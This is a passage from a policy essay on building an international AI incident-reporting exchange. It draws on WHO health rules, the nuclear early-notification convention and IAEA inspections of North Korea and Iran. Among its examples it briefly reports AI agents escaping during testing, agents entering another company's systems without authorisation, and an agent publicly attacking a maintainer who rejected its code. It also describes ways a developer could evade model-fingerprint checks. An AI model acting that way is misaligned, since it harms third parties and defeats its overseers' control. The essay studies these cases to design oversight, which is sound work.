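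If WHO learns of an outbreak from a newspaper or a foreign laboratory, it has to ask the country concerned to verify the report before acting on it, and it offers to help assess the risk. If the country declines the offer and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows, after taking the country's views into account. Until the 2024 amendments, telling other states was only an option.

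WHO must be more discreet with a government's own notifications. It generally does not share them with other states until it has declared an international emergency, it has confirmed international spread, it has evidence that control measures will probably fail or that the country cannot carry them out, or traffic across borders calls for immediate measures. WHO must consult the government before sharing them but does not need its consent. The Director-General can also declare an emergency over the country's objection, after trying for 48 hours to reach agreement and convening outside experts.

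WHO's arrangement gives governments a reason to report promptly. Those that do get some confidentiality and a chance to explain themselves. If a government stays silent, WHO may circulate someone else's account. A shared body for AI could offer the same terms. If Kenya reported that an American model had disabled a hospital's computers, the body would give the US government 24 hours to respond, then warn the other partners whether or not it had replied.

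### Indonesia's viruses and China's pneumonia

In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than almost any other country, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that foreign companies used freely shared samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The new Regulations, which took effect that June, require governments to send "public health information" and to facilitate the transport of specimens. They do not expressly require governments to share samples, so lawyers disagreed about whether Indonesia had broken them. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on a framework under which manufacturers give vaccines and money in return for access to viruses.

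In AI, the equivalents of virus samples are logs, prompts and access to the model. A government could report that an agent had escaped but withhold everything others would need to find out why. The duty should therefore list the material that governments must share after the alert. Supari's complaint could also recur. If Kenya's incident reports help American developers improve their products, Kenya will reasonably expect something in return, perhaps early fixes or help with testing.

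COVID-19 was a harder test of the Regulations. On 31 December 2019 WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources rather than from a Chinese notification. It asked China to verify the reports on 1 January and received details on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. It informed other governments on 5 January and declared an emergency on 30 January.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably qualified as an emergency by 22 January 2020. The panel thought the Regulations themselves had slowed WHO down, and it wanted WHO to be able to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. A separate committee that reviewed the Regulations that year put more weight on governments' failure to carry out their existing duties.

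Both criticisms are fair, but the world heard about COVID-19 within weeks of the first known cases, compared with three months for SARS. Faster online communication must explain some of the improvement. WHO's right to use unofficial reports also helped, because it could ask questions without waiting for China to report. The 24-hour deadline helped less. It made China's lateness easy to establish, but WHO could not penalize China and had no other way to get the details.

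### What continued after two countries left

WHO regulations and amendments bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so a government that does nothing accepts them. This default is useful, but an election before the deadline can bring in a government that objects. The Biden administration started the latest round of amendments by submitting proposals in January 2022. Members adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, and in September WHO gave governments ten months to object. Donald Trump took office during those ten months, and his administration rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline.

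Ten other states rejected the amendments. Seven of the eleven said that they needed parliamentary approval first, while Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons. A three-month deadline would have passed before Trump's inauguration, but it would have forced even more states to reject the amendments because their parliaments lacked time to approve them.

Trump has twice given notice that the United States would leave WHO itself. When the country joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw with a year's notice if it paid its dues. Trump first gave notice in 2020, but Biden took office and cancelled it before the year was up. Trump gave notice again on 22 January 2025, two days into his new term, and the withdrawal was to take effect on 22 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

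A notice period therefore protects an agreement only if an election comes in time. If presidents gave notice at random points in a four-year term, one year's notice would outlast the term in 25% of cases, and two years' notice in 50%. A president who gives notice in the first week of a term can wait out either notice period. Partners would still gain a year or two to find other sources of information.

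It is disputed whether the United States has legally left the World Health Organization. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that it has not, because it had to pay what it owed before leaving and at least $133 million was outstanding. On that view, it is an inactive member, like the Soviet-bloc states that walked out around 1950 and returned after paying a fraction of their arrears.

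Argentina never had a right to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO). It announced its formal exit on 17 March 2026, according to Dawn's *Argentina withdraws from World Health Organisation* (2026), but Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* reports that WHO's Director-General had advised members not to accept the notification as effective. In May the members took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable for now, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Leaving Argentina's status ambiguous does little harm and will make it easier for a later government to return.

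The flow of US flu information to WHO did not follow the country's legal membership status. In February 2025, when the United States was undoubtedly still a member, WHO reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had stopped sending it seasonal flu data and had ended direct contact about flu, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. A year later, weeks after the official exit, CDC staff joined the WHO meeting that recommends flu vaccine strains, and their department said they would share surveillance data, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026).

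The United States probably returned out of self-interest, because it needs results from the flu network's more than 150 laboratories in 130 countries to choose its own vaccines. But the department described a limited technical role at one meeting and did not promise to keep reporting outbreaks. American access to international disease surveillance data was also unresolved when the United States left the WHO, according to National Herald's *US completes withdrawal from WHO but ties remain unresolved*.

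| | United States | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 amendments | Rejected | Rejected |
| 24-hour duty in the original Regulations | Unclear, partly because its membership is in dispute | Government says it will keep complying |
| Flu data | Stopped in early 2025; shared at the February 2026 meeting | No announced change |
| PAHO | Still a member in February 2026, with unpaid dues | Still a member |

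Trump also refused in his withdrawal order to let the revised Regulations bind the United States, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. Argentina's ambassador, by contrast, told WHO's board that his country would keep respecting the Regulations and work more closely with PAHO, which has its own budget and decision-making (Fletcher 2026, *Argentina*). No major outbreak has yet tested that promise.

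Governments that design an AI exchange should put the duty to notify in a separate agreement, so that a country can leave the organisation and still be bound by the duty. They should also tie the duty to something the country wants. For example, an American government that had lost interest in AI diplomacy might still want Japan or Britain to tell it that criminals were using an American model against American banks.

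### The nuclear convention's narrower duty

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it took effect that October. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on the subject in 1985.

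A country that has a nuclear accident must notify the states the accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA, and give its time, place and nature. The convention requires this notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The country must then supply what it knows about the cause and the release. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

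The country where the accident happened applies that test itself, and the convention has no procedure like WHO's for demanding verification within a day. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no other government admitted an accident. The levels found elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so the country responsible could have argued that it owed no notification.

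Other countries can detect nuclear fallout with their own instruments, but an AI agent that escapes inside a company's network may leave no trace abroad. An AI agreement that copied the wording used for nuclear accidents would therefore make it even easier for a government to stay silent.

### Eight criteria tried on ten incidents

Researchers have started to work out which AI events should trigger an international report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws on rules from health, finance, aviation and other fields to build a flowchart with eight criteria.

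| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military? |
| Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
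| Harm | Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind? |
| Spread | Does containing it require other countries? |
| Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

An event that meets the third criterion goes straight to international coordination, even if nobody has been hurt. The researchers modelled this on the diseases that must always be reported under the health rules. They left out intent because officials can rarely establish it in time and because those rules apply whether or not an outbreak was deliberate.

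They then walked ten real incidents through the flowchart, asking what it would have recommended and on what evidence.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Coordinate internationally | Espionage by Chinese state-linked hackers using Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in chatbots' training data |
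| Share information or offer help | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The flowchart worked easily for the espionage case, a single event with a clear role for AI. The deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified only after the researchers had grouped many small cases together. Even then, neither met the intended threshold, which was the fourth of five severity levels in any one category of harm. The assessors used their own judgement in deciding to escalate, and officials under a reluctant minister could have decided differently. The researchers also chose and scored the ten incidents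 themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. The exercise is better evidence of where rules fail than of how often this flowchart would work.

They identified four design patterns that cause officials to miss incidents. The most serious for an alert system is waiting for confirmed harm before requiring a report. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model's weights but may never learn what the thief did with them, while a government that sees a resulting attack may not know where the model came from. European and Californian laws both mostly require harm to have occurred before an incident must be reported.

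Assessing each incident alone hides harm that accumulates. At the peak, users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour with Grok, and each might have been rated minor or moderate. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

Some legal thresholds are also impossible to apply. A developer cannot tell from its data whether an event has infringed any European law that protects fundamental rights. California's thresholds, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, are clear but so high that many damaging incidents fall below them. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's financial rules, which set several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

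The last pattern is treating a continuing condition as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This has no start date, and there is no incident to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and reporting an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what to count and collect enough data for a baseline. Because these figures would be due on fixed dates, partners would also notice quickly if a new government stopped sending them.

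### A short list that a new government would inherit

An AI agreement could include a short list of cases that governments must always report and a few questions for deciding whether to report others. Three of the four triggers below come from the immediate-escalation criterion. The fourth covers discoveries made without an incident, such as the weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026.

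| Always notify when | What officials could still dispute |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or leaks a frontier model's weights | Whether the copy is complete |
| A model acts on outside systems without its developer's authorisation | Whether the developer had authorised the action |
| A model gives a user substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction | Whether the help was substantial |
| A developer finds a way to break security that other countries rely on | Whether the method works in practice |

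A Californian official concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, a debatable decision that nobody outside could easily overturn. Under the second trigger, the only question would have been whether OpenAI's agents had entered another company's systems without authorisation, and OpenAI had publicly said that they had. A new government that wanted to stay silent would have had to deny a known fact or openly break the agreement. Its lawyers and focal point would also have had a clear rule to cite against the minister.

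Fixed lists are always somewhat out of date. The health list includes SARS because of the 2003 outbreak, and no list could have named COVID-19 before it appeared. For AI events that aren't on a list, officials could ask whether the harm is serious, whether the behaviour is new, whether the same model or weakness exists in other countries, and whether another government would need to act. If they answered yes to at least two of these questions, they would have to send an alert. This test leaves more to judgement than a list does, but officials would have to record their four answers, and partners could ask to see them later.

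A trigger can also be tailored to each model. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before release, with evidence for each claim that the model is safe. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency. If the developer claimed that the model could not help a programmer without security training to find and exploit software flaws, it would have to report any credible example to the contrary, even if no harm resulted.

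Ortega's proposal would catch many near misses that a fixed list omits. But developers would write the claims that define their own duties, and it is hard to show that an incident weakens a vague claim. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the escapes during testing in July 2026. It works better as a supplement to the list than as a replacement.

Neither approach covers military systems unless governments agree to include them, which they probably will not. A hostile administration could then try to label an embarrassing incident military to avoid reporting it. The agreement should therefore exclude only systems that armed forces were operating at the time of the incident, and should still require an alert if such a system damages civilian computers abroad.

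### How long each legal form takes, and how long it lasts

| Form | Time to agree | How a new government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Weeks to months | Ignore it from the first day |
| Agreement between agencies | Months | Order the agency to stop |
| National statute | Usually one to three years | Win a vote to repeal it, or neglect to enforce it |
| Treaty or binding regulation | Five months after Chernobyl; more often three or four years | Give notice, often of a year, or stay and fail to comply |

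Declarations are the quickest to write, but they can still fail. Objections from the United States and the EU stopped United Nations members from endorsing a declaration on future pandemics, according to CIDRAP's *US, EU object to UN declaration on future pandemics*. Agencies can often move faster because they need fewer signatures. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI testing in April 2024, five months after announcing their AI safety institutes.

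Treaties usually take much longer. The health rules that followed SARS took effect in 2007, four years after the epidemic, and the latest amendments took effect more than three and a half years after the first American proposals. If governments began negotiating a treaty in 2026 and the exchange waited for it, there might be no binding duty to notify until 2030.

The most durable legal form for a notification duty depends on the country. American presidents have withdrawn from several treaties without a vote in Congress, but they cannot repeal a statute without one. In the United States, a federal law requiring officials to notify partners would therefore probably offer more protection than a treaty, although passing it would be harder than signing a memorandum. A British government with a secure majority could withdraw from a treaty or repeal a statute within months.

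A notification law should make sharing the default. It could require the office that receives a developer's report to alert foreign partners within 24 hours unless a named minister refuses in writing and tells the legislature. Under most present arrangements, an official can keep the information from partners by doing nothing. An administration could still dismiss the office's staff or defund it, so partners should send test messages to check that it still responds.

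Governments can combine these forms. They could sign agency agreements now, naming focal points and using the short list of triggers, and then put the same list into national law. They should also have a treaty text ready. After Chernobyl, governments agreed within five months to terms they might have resisted for years, and they already had the IAEA's guidelines to work from.

### Whether binding duties would keep governments out

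Many diplomats would object that an exchange with a binding duty will have fewer members. Recent events partly support this objection. Eleven states rejected the health amendments, and neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Declaration, even though it is not binding.

Yet almost every country accepted the 24-hour duty to report outbreaks, and most states with nuclear power plants have joined the nuclear convention. Neither agreement includes penalties for failing to report. When WHO's members revised the Regulations in 2024, the United States and the EU wanted a stronger compliance mechanism, but the members settled on a committee that can only advise and assist. Governments seem to resist penalties and outside authority over their policies more than they resist a narrow duty to notify.

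The objection is strongest for the country that matters most. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exchange has ten members, that 70% of incidents occur at developers in the United States, and that the other nine members have equal shares of the rest. Members report 40% of their incidents under a voluntary arrangement and 80% under a binding one, but four of the ten refuse to be bound.

| Rule for membership | Share of incidents reported if the United States accepts the duty | If it refuses |
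|---|---|---|
| Voluntary for everyone | 40% | 40% |
| Binding, and those who refuse must leave | 69% | 16% |
| Binding for those who accept, voluntary for the rest | 75% | 48% |

Excluding states that refuse would be worth the risk only if the chance of American acceptance is above about 45%. The mixed arrangement does better than a purely voluntary one whether or not the United States accepts. The International Health Regulations already work somewhat like this, since states that reject an amendment remain under the older text.

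Governments willing to accept the duty might choose the easier terms once these were available. Members could discourage this by giving alerts to everyone but reserving the full technical reports for governments that have accepted the duty. The United States would lose little at first without the full reports, because most of them would concern its own developers. It would have more reason to accept the duty as foreign victims and testing institutes contributed more of the evidence.

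## Giving an international body its own access to information and protecting it

A government with a duty to notify still controls most of the evidence about whether it has anything to report. WHO can read newspapers and ask questions, but it cannot enter a laboratory uninvited. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, sends its own staff into nuclear plants to take measurements and keeps its own records of the results. People who call for an international AI agency usually have the IAEA in mind.

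Governments have trusted the IAEA with industrial secrets and intelligence for decades. Two of them, North Korea and Iran, shut out its inspectors after years of close monitoring, and their cases show designers what such a body keeps when a government stops cooperating.

### From declaration to inspection

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements of some kind, according to the IAEA.

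The state first declares its material and the design of every facility that handles it. It then reports each change, such as a shipment of fuel, and periodically draws up a balance of what came in, what went out and what should be left. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency received about 700,000 accounting entries a year. Its staff compare these reports with one another before any inspectors travel. If one country reports exporting ten tonnes of uranium and the buyer reports receiving nine, the difference has to be explained.

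Inspectors then visit the plants to check operating records against the state's reports, measure the material and take samples, including dust wiped from surfaces, which can reveal what a plant has processed. Routine inspections are limited to agreed points through which material should flow. The agency can ask for a special inspection if the state's information does not satisfy it, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards.

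Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. Inspectors who find a broken seal know that somebody may have opened the container, although a seal cannot prevent this. They call an unbroken record from these devices "continuity of knowledge", and while they have it, they do not need to measure everything again at each visit. In one earlier year, the agency had 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in use and made 3,011 field checks, according to the American Nuclear Society.

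The IAEA publishes its safeguards conclusions each year, and reports that for 2024 it reached one for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the other fifteen had an old form of agreement, meant for countries with little nuclear material, that the agency's board judged too weak in 2005. An AI body should also be free to publish "no conclusion". Otherwise a government that gave it almost no access could still claim a clean result.

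This system worked well for material that states had declared. But Iraq built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then also began to look for undeclared activities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012).

The main legal result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Under it, states disclose their nuclear research, every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Inspectors can usually visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. The Arms Control Association describes this as a shift from counting known material to assessing a country's whole nuclear programme. By mid-2025,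 144 states had a protocol in force, but the agency still had only the narrower rights in the remaining 47.

### Using intelligence and keeping it secret

The IAEA has no spies, but members that do may give it satellite photographs, records of suspicious purchases or other evidence about another country. Such material is a very small part of what the agency receives, and some of it has turned out to be wrong. Specialists check whether a claim is technically plausible and compare it with declarations, samples and public sources. If it still seems to matter, the agency first asks the accused state to explain, and may follow up with an inspection.

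A state that shares intelligence with an international agency may expose how it collected the evidence, and the agency may look like that state's tool. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, nevertheless considers such sharing critical to verification. Russia and Iran have objected to the practice (Hibbs 2012, *Intel Inside*), and Russia led about a dozen states in resisting the wider changes to safeguards.

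The IAEA needs a confidentiality system of rules, staff controls and infrastructure to keep sensitive submissions from spreading. Its safeguards department uses a computer system separate from the rest of the organisation, and staff may open a file only if their duties require it. Under IAEA rules, the board can decide to publish summary lists of the items under safeguards, but it needs the agreement of every state directly concerned to publish more.

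A supplier can keep some originator control over its evidence by briefing a few officials in person and taking the documents back afterward. This protects the source but leaves the agency with less evidence to consult if the supplier's next government stops cooperating.

### The disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, gives the fullest account of why governments would trust an international body with secrets. It starts with a state that has evidence of another's wrongdoing. Disclosing the evidence would help to stop or punish the offender, but others would adapt in ways that hurt the discloser, for instance by changing their telephones or moving a laboratory underground. When Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves in Bosnia, Serb forces went back and destroyed the graves.

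The state could remove the sensitive details and publish only its conclusion, as in a tearline report. Tearlines are good for warnings, because a hospital, for example, can act on a warning without seeing the proof. Tearlines are much worse for accusations, because other governments know the accuser has an interest in the outcome and may suspect it of manipulating them.

An international body offers a third choice. It receives the evidence privately, has its own experts test it, and publishes a conclusion that others are more likely to believe. The body can be useful without being leak-proof. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but used it anyway because it kept everyone else out.

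Suppose Britain has evidence about a dangerous foreign model. In invented figures, convincing nine partners is worth 30, and the harm if the evidence spreads is 100. The body's conclusion achieves 80% of the benefit, and each holder of the evidence has a 4% chance of leaking it each year, as assumed earlier.

| Britain's choice | Net value if the evidence is sensitive for one year | For five years |
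|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Publish everything | −70 | −70 |
| Send it to nine partners | −0.7 | −54.1 |
| Give it only to the shared body | 20.0 | 5.5 |

For evidence that stays sensitive for five years, the body is the best choice if its annual risk of a leak is below about 5.3%. If the risk is higher, Britain should not share the evidence at all.

If the evidence concerns a British developer and would embarrass the British government, sharing it would hurt Britain, so its best choice is to stay silent even if the body never leaks. Carnegie and Carson make the same point about states that hold evidence against themselves or their allies. This seriously limits an AI exchange, because the American government would mostly hold evidence about American companies. Good confidentiality might persuade Britain to share what it knows about an American model, but it gives the American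 government little reason to submit the same facts. For those facts, the body needs its own access or a reporting duty that the American government accepts.

Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the theory in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysing every known case of a country seeking nuclear weapons. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, members shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. For the book they also surveyed 106 international organisations, and almost half had some process for keeping submissions confidential.

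The finding on sharing is more convincing than the one on suspected facilities. The reforms came in the early 1990s, just after the Cold War ended and inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme, and those events alone could have reduced the number of suspected facilities. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the end of the Cold War helped make the reforms possible. Some evidence from outside the nuclear field also supports the theory. American officials had withheld intelligence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but supplied important evidence once the tribunal had procedures to protect it.

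### Who directs the inspectors' attention

If an international body relies on tips from its members, the member with the most information influences which countries the body examines. *Secrets in Global Governance* compares this power to a spigot that a government can turn on and off. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other member does. According to the review *Briefly Noted* (2021), the agency has therefore looked harder at Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan.

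South Korea and Egypt both belong to the NPT and had both failed to declare some nuclear activities, so they are better examples than Pakistan, which never joined and where the IAEA may inspect only particular facilities. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, asks why the agency's board did not report either country to the Security Council. His question suggests that favouritism can enter when governments vote on a finding, even if the inspectors were even-handed.

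Carnegie and Carson accept that confidentiality has drawbacks. It gives informed states a subtle form of influence, and it makes the body harder to hold to account, because outsiders cannot check the evidence behind its judgements. They think clear procedures and a record of rejecting bad evidence can preserve the body's reputation for fairness. In a companion article, *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, they argue that publicity can also do damage, because exposing violations can weaken a set of rules by showing how often states break them.

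An AI body could limit the problem by testing every frontier model on a fixed schedule and using tips only to add tests. It could also publish the share of its inquiries that began with a tip and the countries those inquiries concerned, without naming who supplied the tips. If an American administration stopped supplying intelligence, the scheduled tests would continue as long as the body had access to the models.

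### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two sites that might hold the missing nuclear waste. The agency asked to inspect them, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. That year the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2021).

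The NPT lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are. North Korea gave notice, then suspended it one day before the three months ran out. Under a 1994 deal with the Clinton administration, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze.

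The Bush administration distrusted that deal. In October 2002 it accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and oil deliveries soon stopped. In December North Korea removed seals, disabled cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, but this made little practical difference because the last inspectors had left ten days before the announcement.

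About 8,000 spent fuel rods had been in a pond under IAEA seals, with enough plutonium in them for perhaps half a dozen bombs. North Korea later said that it had extracted the plutonium, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal and left again in 2009. Satellites can show steam from a reactor, and earthquake sensors can detect tests, but neither can measure how much plutonium the country holds. More than twenty years after inspectors first left, the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea as a priority.

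### Iran stays but keeps inspectors out

Iran stopped some inspections without leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, it had accepted extra monitoring, including of the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras in June 2022. The agency has said that it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made without that monitoring in place.

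In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran then passed a law that placed conditions on its cooperation with the IAEA, conditions that the U.S. government called "undue" (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). The agency maintained that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and asked for a special report on the enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025).

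A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that in June the IAEA's board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council. By September Grossi was calling the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

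The dispute was unresolved when the board met on 19 November 2026. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors away.

Iran considers routine inspections "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to state broadcaster PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The argument has some force, since a leaked report on the uranium's location would show attackers where to strike. But it does not explain why inspectors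 could visit so few of the undamaged plants.

| | North Korea after 2002 | Iran after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to admit inspectors | Disputed | Still in force |
| Access | None, except to monitor a shutdown from 2007 to 2009 | Some undamaged sites; only Bushehr in the latest quarter |
| What the agency could still use | Old declarations and samples, satellite images | The same, plus its last measurements of the uranium |
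| What it lost | Track of the sealed fuel and of everything produced later | Track of the highly enriched uranium and, since 2021, of centrifuge production |

Inspectors who return to a site can measure what is there that day, but they cannot reconstruct what happened while they were away. The International Atomic Energy Agency's last estimate was that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. If inspectors later find 300 kilograms, they may not be able to tell whether the rest is under rubble or in another building.

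The changes of government that most unsettled these arrangements were in Washington, where new presidents rejected their predecessors' deals. That does not excuse North Korea's or Iran's breaches, but it should worry anyone who plans to obtain access through a side deal. The monitoring of North Korea's freeze and of Iran's centrifuge workshops depended on bargains that another government could abandon. If China admitted AI inspectors in return for American chips, the next American president could end the inspections by stopping the chips.

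The notice period did not protect access in either case. North Korea ended access before it gave its final notice, and Iran never gave notice. Comprehensive safeguards agreements also lapse when a state leaves the NPT, so a country can build up nuclear material under inspection, then withdraw and keep it. Goldschmidt has long argued that states in breach should have to accept safeguards that remain in force after withdrawal.

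### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI projects. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. A month later, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea but noted that only member states could create one. The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September 2026 asked governments to explore a similar institution.

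The most common reply is that models are not like uranium. Missing uranium can show up as a shortage in the accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so comparing inputs and outputs would not reveal the theft. Models can also be diverted and used much faster. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within about a month because making a bomb from it takes time, whereas a thief could copy a model in hours and start using it the same day.

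Supporters answer that inspectors could count the computer chips instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit proposed one scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, the developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the two matched. This could expose a large undeclared training run if inspectors could find the chips. It would be much less useful against a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Any threshold set in computing power also becomes outdated as developers learn to train models with less.

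A second objection is that an AI agency would need a kind of access that the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, have never granted to the IAEA. The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including the United States and China, voluntarily offer some civilian facilities for inspection, and the agency chooses which of those to inspect.

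In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues suggest that an international organisation certify countries instead of inspecting companies, much as aviation authorities check whether a country supervises its airlines properly. Member countries would refuse to trade in AI products with countries that failed certification. Governments would still inspect companies themselves, which should make the scheme easier to accept. The drawback for an incident exchange is that a new government could inherit its predecessor's certificate and neglect enforcement for a long time before the next review.

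Most of these objections concern an agency that would stop dangerous AI development. A body that only checked and preserved incident reports would need to know whether a report is true and what the reporting government left out, but it would not need to find every chip or every copy of a model.

### What a shared AI body could hold

A shared body could begin as an archive, which requires no right to enter facilities. Its analysts could use the stored incident records and evaluation results to compare a new failure with earlier ones, even after the government that reported the earlier ones had stopped cooperating.

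The body could also hold fingerprints of the models that testers examined. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the file containing the model's weights. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can rebuild the model from the string. An inspector could later calculate the fingerprint of the model in a hospital's system and check whether it was the version that passed the tests.

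| Item | What it lets partners check | How it fails after a government cuts access |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Whether a failure has happened before | No new cases arrive from that country |
| Evaluation results | Whether a newer version behaves worse | They describe models that customers no longer use |
| Fingerprints | Whether a model is the one testers examined | Every update produces an unknown fingerprint |

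A fingerprint can stop matching whenever a developer changes its model, and developers do this constantly, often harmlessly. The body could also record how a model answers a secret set of questions, since a slightly altered version should answer most of them in the same way. But a developer that learned the questions could train a different model to imitate the answers. Neither method can reveal a model that the developer never declared. Iraq exploited a similar gap in nuclear inspections before 1991.

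The archive would also go out of date faster than the IAEA's. A measurement of plutonium from 1992 is still useful because plutonium lasts for thousands of years. Anthropic, however, launched Mythos 5.1 within about two months of AISI's July 2026 incident with Mythos 5, so a body that lost access in August would have had good records of a model that was no longer the newest by September.

### Inspecting private companies

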